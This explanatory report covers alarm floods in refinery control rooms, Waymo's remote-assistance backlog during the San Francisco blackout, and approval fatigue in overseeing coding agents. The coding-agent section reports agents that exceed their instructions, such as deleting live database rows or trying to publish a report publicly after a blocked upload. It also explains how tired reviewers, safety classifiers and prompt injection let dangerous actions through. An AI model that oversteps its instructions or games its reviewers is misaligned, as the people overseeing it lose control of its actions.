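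The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by delaying and distracting the operators. The timing supports this conclusion, since seven minutes passed between the first alarm about the fuel gas mix drum and the radio call, and the console produced 55 alarms in that time. The drum alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but the operators still had to notice the colour among the other alarms.

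The alarm flood was only part of the reason the operators missed the source. In 2019, operators had opened the same valve to relieve the same drum, and naphtha had flowed through the same bypass into the fuel gas mix drum. The company's investigation of that incident led to no long-term action on the overflow. If the operators had trained on the 2019 incident, they might have recognised the flow alarm among hundreds of others.

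### How the standards measure alarm load

Three documents contain most of the limits that plants use. EEMUA 191 (fourth edition, 2024) is a guide for industrial plants. ISA-18.2 (2016) is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022) is its international counterpart. The two standards share most of their measures.

| Measure, for one operator | Usual limit |
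|---|---|
| Average rate | About six alarms an hour is acceptable, and about 12 is the most that an operator can manage |
| Alarm flood | Begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do |
| Time spent in flood | Less than about 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |
| Repeating alarms | The ten most frequent alarms make up at most about 5% of the total, and none switches rapidly on and off |
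| Long-standing alarms | Fewer than five have been active for more than a day |

The threshold for ending a flood is lower than the threshold for starting one, so that a rate hovering around ten alarms per ten minutes counts as one long flood rather than several short ones. Plants often simplify this by dividing the day into fixed ten-minute periods and counting those with more than ten alarms. This can miss a short flood. For example, if 18 alarms arrive within four minutes, nine before the hour and nine after it, neither period has more than ten alarms.

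Long-standing alarms fill the list on which new alarms appear, even though they do not add to the alarm rate. An operator who has seen the same 40 alarms for a week can easily overlook a new one.

#### A whole shift of flooding within the monthly limit

The documents differ most in how they treat a single upset. ISA-18.2 applies its 1% limit to at least 30 days of data. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the limit even if one operator spends nearly a whole shift in a flood. The standard recommends recording the number of floods and the length, alarm count and peak rate of each, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the standard sets no targets for these measures.

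EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as "definitely excessive" and likely to make the operator give up on the alarm system. Alarms averaged 102 per ten minutes over the last 75 minutes at Toledo, and 250 per ten minutes, or 125 for each operator, over the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven.

Average alarm rates at the Toledo refinery gave little warning of the accident. The console met the company's own targets in four of the first six months of 2022 (though the refinery was shut down in two of those four), and on the day before the accident only one ten-minute period exceeded ten alarms. On the day of the accident, 99 of the 144 periods did. Those 99 periods alone make up 2.3% of September, so the refinery would have exceeded the 1% limit that month, but nobody could have calculated this until after the fire.

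The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, and asked the refinery's present owner to adopt EEMUA's guidance for upsets. According to a later summary by the board, the owner has done so and now analyses floods daily as well as monthly. When a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, staff must review the episode and identify what to change.

#### Where the limit of ten comes from

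The limits are based mainly on experience. EEMUA's figures draw partly on a survey of British control rooms in the 1990s. A consortium of companies that studies plant upsets says people can analyse and react to at most about ten alarms in ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes this figure but notes that the number that overwhelms an operator varies with the process, the site and the person.

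A rough calculation suggests that the limits are not too strict. At the IChemE figure of about ten minutes per alarm, an operator handling alarms one at a time would need the full hour for six. Ten alarms in ten minutes leave one minute for each, which is enough only if several have the same cause or need very little thought. A plant that often runs at nine alarms in ten minutes therefore has little margin of safety.

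The priority shares also offer less protection in a flood than they seem to. If 5% of alarms are high priority, 281 alarms in ten minutes include about 14 high-priority ones, which is enough to count as a flood even if the operator ignores all the others.

### Remedies that can hide a danger

Alarm rationalisation removes alarms that were never needed. The remaining alarms are each useful, but operators cannot manage them all at once. Most further remedies therefore hide some of them under certain conditions, and each of these remedies can also hide an alarm that the operator needs to see.

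*Grouping by cause* replaces several related alarms with one. For the stopped pump, the console could show "feed pump stopped" and list the low flow and low level underneath. Grouping can hide a second fault that has the same symptoms. If a pipe downstream also splits, the operator may attribute the low flow and level to the stopped pump and miss the split. The group should therefore cover only the readings that a stopped pump would produce, and end when the pump restarts.

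*State-based suppression* silences alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current condition, such as low-flow alarms on a unit that staff have shut down. It works only if the control system has the right information about that condition. At Milford Haven the system showed a shut valve as open, and a suppression rule that relied on this signal could have silenced the wrong alarms. A mistake in such a rule is also hard to notice, because the only sign of it is that an alarm doesn't sound. Toledo's new policy allows suppression after a major event only if the alarms are irrelevant to the operator and silencing them can't create a hazard.

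*Shelving* lets an operator hide an alarm for a limited time. The operator at Toledo who shelved the alarms for the gas plant's tower may well have known that its level was high, and the alarms were adding to the alarm load. But once they were hidden, nothing on the alarm list connected the tower with the liquid in the fuel gas mix drum. Toledo allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours, long enough for an alarm shelved on one shift to stay hidden into the next. Shorter limits help, as does a list of shelved alarms that the outgoing operator goes through at handover. It's probably better not to allow shelving at all for an alarm that guards against an overflow.

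Filtering repeated alarms looks like the safest remedy. Plants can use deadbands, short delays before an alarm sounds, and "off-delays", which keep an alarm active for a while after the reading recovers so that a flickering signal counts once. The Safety Board concludes that fuller use of these techniques would have made the alarm flood at Toledo more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

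Judging by the Board's counts, filtering would probably have reduced the flood but not ended it. In the last 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and the six most frequent accounted for 47% of the total. Silencing those six would have left about 54 alarms every ten minutes. If each of the 203 alarms had sounded only once, the operators would still have had 27 every ten minutes, which is within EEMUA's "hard to cope with" range. Filtering might have helped more by changing what the operators saw, since a single steady alarm for high flow into the drum is easier to think about than one that appears 22 times in a minute among dozens of others.

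Operators can also reduce the alarm load by stopping the process. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judges that shutting down the unit at Toledo, or circulating the oil within it, would probably have let the staff cope with the alarms and find the open valve. The British regulator likewise criticised the attempts to keep the Milford Haven unit running. Shutting down a refinery is expensive and carries its own risks, so people in the middle of an upset tend to believe one more adjustment will bring recovery. A rule agreed in advance could help. For example, it could require an operator who has had more than 50 alarms in each of three successive ten-minute periods to put the unit into a safe state. At Toledo the rate was above 50 alarms per ten minutes for about four hours in total.

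### The San Francisco blackout

Remote operations centres face a different kind of flood, in which one event causes many machines to request help. Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes send a question to a human helper, who gives advice but does not drive the car.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, the car sends a helper a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

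Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the state regulator. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests for help rose far above normal, and the helpers took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to get cars off the streets.

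Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be a count of stops, not cars. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the checks that caused the trouble may have affected only a minority of crossings.

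#### The fire department on hold

The city's emergency staff had to reach Waymo through a separate hotline, which was also overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

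A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold some ten minutes later. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. During an earlier emergency that June, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message.

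The surge in requests to helpers did not cause all of this. A Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge Waymo describes. The city's records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but they are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's managers apologised. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, who is responsible for how the cars drive, said that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at unlit traffic lights had together caused the surge. The company declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff to answer requests.

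Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The company's account mostly supports this, since the cars did what their designers intended. But having each car send its own request about the same blackout was a software decision, and it determined how much work reached the helpers.

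### Twenty helpers and thirty requests a minute

Waymo has not published the length of its queue, but an invented example shows how quickly one can grow. Suppose a company has 20 helpers who each clear one request a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute, so half the helpers are free at any moment. Then a blackout raises the rate to 30 a minute for half an hour.

The helpers clear 20 of the 30 requests that arrive each minute, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting. At 20 a minute, the helpers need 15 minutes to clear them, so a new request has to wait 15 minutes. In general, if requests arrive at a rate *a* and staff clear them at a lower rate *c*, after time *t* the queue is (*a* − *c*) × *t* and the wait for a new request is (*a* − *c*) × *t*/*c*.

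| Minutes after the surge begins | Requests arriving per minute | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 30, then back to 10 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 45 | 10 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | None |

The queue takes as long to clear as it took to build, even though requests return to normal immediately. This may partly explain why reports to the city about Waymo's cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended its service. The cars also still had to cross dark intersections to finish their trips or reach a depot.

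#### What the daily average conceals

Over the whole day, the example company receives 15,000 requests, an average of 10.4 a minute, and its helpers are busy 52% of the time. If requests outside the surge get an immediate answer, the average wait for the day is 36 seconds. During the surge, however, 1,200 cars wait an average of seven and a half minutes, all within the same hour and probably in the same streets. A manager who looked only at the daily figures might decide that the company had too many helpers.

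For the same reason, the number of cars per helper is a poor measure of whether staffing is adequate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That could be ample if each car needs a minute of help every two hours, but far too few if each needs a minute of help every ten minutes. To judge staffing, a company needs to know how many requests its cars would send in the busiest hour it must be able to handle, how long each request takes, and how long a car can safely wait.

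The company would need 29 helpers instead of 20 to keep the longest wait in the example under two minutes. About two-thirds of them would be idle on an ordinary day, which is expensive and looks wasteful. The company could instead keep people on call who normally do other work, but they would have to start within minutes to help. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

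The simple calculation may be too optimistic, because a stopped car can block others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. If every 20 waiting cars in the example caused one additional request each minute, the queue would hold about 700 requests after half an hour instead of 300, and a new request would wait 35 minutes.

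#### Answering one question for the whole fleet

When many requests are about the same thing, reducing their number works better than adding helpers. In the example, removing a third of the requests would stop the queue from growing. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information when they reach a dark traffic light. Jain said at the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

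This groups requests by cause, as control rooms do with alarms, and it has the same weakness. One answer for the whole region may be wrong at a particular intersection, for example where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did that evening. The cars need to keep sending requests about anything the blackout does not explain.

Waymo has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. An early alert is valuable because the queue grows until someone intervenes. If the example company stopped the surge after five minutes, the longest wait would be two and a half minutes instead of 15. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. The alert should depend on the rate of requests or the length of the queue, since a daily average would hardly change.

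When a queue forms, the order in which helpers take requests matters. Together, 20 helpers finish one request every three seconds on average. With 300 requests waiting, a car that is blocking an ambulance waits 15 minutes if helpers take requests in order of arrival, but about three seconds if it goes to the front. Moving a few such cars forward hardly delays the rest, but helpers have to know which cars these are. On 20 December, much of that information was with dispatchers who were on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created a system for ranking operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

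The state has asked about these arrangements but has not required public measurements of them. Before approving a larger service area in August 2026, the regulator's staff requested Waymo's procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its trolleys, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. The staff found the objection outside the scope of the decision because another department oversees road safety.

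More helpers would not solve every mass stoppage. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams during a storm. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (Campbell, 2026) attributes the jams to the cars' inability to navigate flooded streets, and a prompt answer is of little use to a car that can't act on it. Sharing helpers between cities makes it easier to handle a local surge in requests, such as one caused by a blackout, because the other cities' cars still send requests at their usual rate. Sharing doesn't help in this way when a faulty software update reaches every city on the same night.

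## Approval requests from AI agents

Waymo's cars ask a human helper for confirmation only in unusual situations. A *coding agent*, an AI agent that writes and runs software, may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. *Approval fatigue* is a decline in the attention people give to such requests after answering many of them.

### Why the requests multiply

A coding agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government). An agent asked to repair a failing test might install a missing package, run the test, edit two files, run the test again and upload the result. If the program asked before every command and edit, this one instruction would lead to six approval requests.

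Checking the finished code can't replace approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code. For example, a command that copies a password to a public website can leave the program unchanged.

The requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian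 found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

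Clicking "don't ask again" may be weak evidence that the user thinks a command is safe. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, answers most approval requests in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Reading files and editing code within the project need no review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first applies a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning step by step.

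The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

False alarms therefore do much less harm here than on a hospital ward. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of those cases, the agent would have had to try again, but the user would not have been affected.

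Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or refused an agent's requests in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

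The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800) and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 800 − 6 − 137).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
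|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped alone. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 requests to stop one dangerous command that the classifier had missed. At five seconds a request, that would take about 240 hours.

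A second reviewer helps most when it catches mistakes that the first one misses, but the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

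#### How much of this was fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This decline fits approval fatigue, but it could also mean that people sensibly learned to expect harmless requests, as with nurses and alarms. The comparison could also mislead if testers who clicked through requests quickly saw more of them and so made up more of the later group.

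But fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands and still approved about 874. The testers may have already had a habit of approving, or they may not have understood the commands, and a break every 50 prompts would not help with either problem.

#### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the comparison and chose which results to publish. The testers had no stake in the code, and people guarding their own files would probably be more careful. Such people would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier, so the classifier probably still has some advantage. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

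A more important limit is that the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful actions are dangerous only because the user did not want them. In its earlier article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

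Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The 52 cases even include some that an employee had refused. The testers in the experiment had little chance to use that advantage because they were working on somebody else's project.

Anthropic's evidence from real use has a different weakness, because it comes from sessions that the company's safety system had flagged for review, with the harm in each rated by another AI model. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

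Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't show which method leads to more harm. Suppose people used each method for 100,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two methods were equally safe. The system might flag more automatic sessions because they run longer. Users also chose their own method, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing different work.

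### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. This may be because people review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. If so, a program could ask for approval of the plan and then let the agent carry it out.

But a rejection rate does not measure how well people detect danger, just as a doctor's override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. Most single actions are probably safe, so approving 97% of them may be reasonable. Users have more reasons to reject a plan. It may be too complicated or solve the wrong problem, and it is easy to change before the work begins. The two percentages are also based on different totals. If a task has one plan and 50 action requests, a user who rejects 39% of plans and 3% of actions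 rejects 0.39 plans and 1.5 actions per task on average.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of requests and put dangerous steps into both plans and single requests. In a related experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

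One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Requests to the person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | About 60% |
| Automatic review | Not the main check | About 54% |
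| Standing rules | 10.9 on average | About 40% |

(The percentages in the last column follow from Yan's counts and the reported differences between the groups.)

Fewer approval requests did not lead to better decisions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved most of the actions they had not requested. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under standing rules, people approved 133 at the time, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

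The experiment did not test plans, so reviewing a plan may still work better, but the results suggest that reducing the number of requests is not enough. The group that decided on every action blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. More than a third of the requests that group saw were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants also judged everyday actions such as purchases rather than code. These differences may matter more than the number of requests.

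An agent may not follow the plan that a user approved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Approving a plan protects the user only if something checks that the agent's later actions stay within it. Asking for approval at a few points during the task is a possible compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end.

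### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewing tires people, sending them more requests could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation based on 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model scores each action's risk, and the system sends every action above a chosen score to a human reviewer and lets the rest go ahead automatically.

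The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and then tires. If *C* is the reviewer's capacity and *n* is the number of requests so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), once *n* exceeds *C*.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there. If the reviewer has to answer all 125 requests, the chance is only 20% for almost half of them.

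| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating about two-thirds of the actions lets less danger through than escalating all of them. The automatic system misses some dangerous actions that a person might have caught, but the reviewer is less tired when judging the actions that are escalated.

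Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and the conclusion that full escalation is worse follows largely from that assumption. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety, but not that it does so in any real office, and the two-thirds figure is not a target for a real system.

Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the curve is too optimistic about fresh reviewers, since the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the system escalated all 125 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer would miss about 90% of the dangerous ones. If it escalated only 50 actions, all of them dangerous, the reviewer would still miss about 83%. Sending such a reviewer fewer requests would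 help only a little, and making dangerous requests easier to recognise would help far more.

The set of 125 actions is also unusually difficult, and what counts as dangerous is partly a matter of opinion. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The simulation's labels are one person's judgments about similar cases.

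Attackers can also exploit a tired reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero. This result depends on the same assumed curve.

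An organisation can limit the load without knowing the exact curve. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of reviews each person does in a given period. When requests exceed the cap, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A developer working alone with an agent usually has no colleague to bring in, so slowing down is the main option.

### Whether software should answer instead

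Anthropic argues that automatic review is safer than the way people typically use permission prompts, and its evidence supports this for obviously dangerous commands. The argument is even stronger for users who have turned the prompts off, because their alternative is no review at all. But the company's earlier article conceded that auto mode was arguably worse for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

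Software developer Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe. But he points out that the classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His main worry is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package might include an instruction to download a helper program before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but the program steals data.

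Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test such attacks, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. So although the test is good evidence that the models resisted these particular attacks, it is weak evidence that auto mode added much protection.

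Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious harm. This has a clear advantage over both kinds of review, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command. But it takes effort to set up, and some tasks, such as repairing a live database, need that access.

Mitchell and colleagues think developers should redesign human oversight around what people can do well. Their proposals include showing reviewers a finished batch of related changes, requiring more thought before serious decisions, and giving reviewers breaks. People would also regularly do some of the work without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work. The proposals are based on research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on people supervising coding agents.

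They also warn about companies using approvals to train their models. A tired reviewer may approve any request that sounds confident. If training rewards that approval, later models may produce requests that are easier to approve but no safer. Automatic review would reduce the number of such approvals, but if a company trained the agent on the classifier's decisions, the agent could similarly learn to produce requests that the classifier approves but that are no safer.

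The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks and limits on what agents may do without asking. They differ on what happens to people once the routine requests stop. People may have more attention for the few requests that remain, or they may lose track of the work and be unable to judge those requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data that offer some support for the hopeful view. Experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupted the agent more often. However, they may have been doing harder tasks, and people cannot interrupt an agent that runs overnight while they are asleep.

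Users also need some control over the automatic reviewer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little or no control over. Claude Code lets users add rules and prohibit some actions, but the classifier still has to interpret most requests without them.

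On present evidence, it is probably best to let software handle routine requests and leave a few decisions to people. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic rules for actions that are low-risk and easy to undo, with human review for those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect people outside the organisation. This makes use of the user's knowledge of the task's purpose. The request should state the effect in plain words, such as "delete 4,000 customer records; no backup exists", instead of showing only the command.

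Users also need to be able to answer with more than yes or no. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting them reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. The classifier blocked the attempt, but if a user had refused only that command, the agent might next have asked to publish the report somewhere else.

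### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Their oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The article requires the system to help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. It requires explicit human confirmation in one case. At least two qualified people must separately verify an identification by a remote biometric system,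 such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

An approval button formally lets a person refuse an action, but this may not be effective oversight if people refuse only 14% of dangerous actions. Automatic review could be compatible with Article 14 if people can still understand, override and stop the system. The article sets no minimum rate at which people must catch mistakes, so regulators will have to judge what counts as effective.

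These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples from Annex I. An agent that only writes ordinary software would probably fall outside both lists, while one that screens job applicants would probably be covered. Most systems in use before the relevant date will have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

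## What an unattended process should do when nobody answers

An *unattended process* is an automated process that runs while nobody is watching it, such as a backup that starts at 2 am or an AI agent that works through the night. When it needs a decision, it can send the question up an escalation ladder, but it may get no answer from anyone on the ladder. The process will then do something anyway, even if its designers never decided what.

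### Wait, stop, proceed or use a default

Suppose a program that pays a company's suppliers finds an invoice at 11 pm for ten times the usual amount. It sends a query to the finance manager, who is asleep. The program can hold that payment and wait for a reply, stop the whole payment run, proceed and pay the invoice, or fall back on a default arranged beforehand, such as paying the usual amount and holding the rest.

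| Response to silence | When it suits | What it costs | How people find out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The action is hard to undo and delay is cheap | The delay, for this step and everything that depends on it | The work is unfinished, though it may look merely slow |
| Stop | Carrying on is dangerous and there is a safe place to stop | Lost work, and any danger from the stopped process itself | Usually at once |
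| Proceed | The action is easy to undo and delay is expensive | Any mistake, plus later work that builds on it | Only from a record, because the result looks normal |
| Use a default | A smaller or safer action is available | Whatever the smaller action leaves undone | Only if the process reports that it used the default |

Waiting looks neutral, but it isn't always harmless, as the Waymo cars that waited for help at dark intersections showed. A rough comparison helps to choose between waiting and proceeding. Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *U* the cost of putting it right, *d* the cost of each hour's delay and *H* the number of hours until someone is likely to answer. Proceeding is better if

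*q* × *U* < *d* × *H*.

If an action has a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake that costs €100 to undo, proceeding is better than waiting eight hours when each hour of delay costs more than €1.25. If nobody can undo the action, the loss from a mistake is all the harm it does, and even a small chance of error can justify a long wait.

The formula doesn't account for how people find out what the process did. A process that proceeds without an answer needs to leave a better record than one that waits, because people will ask why a job is unfinished but have no reason to question one that finished normally.

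### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), that treated silence as proof of fraud. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013 and compared the benefits people had claimed with the wages employers reported. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened when the two did not match.

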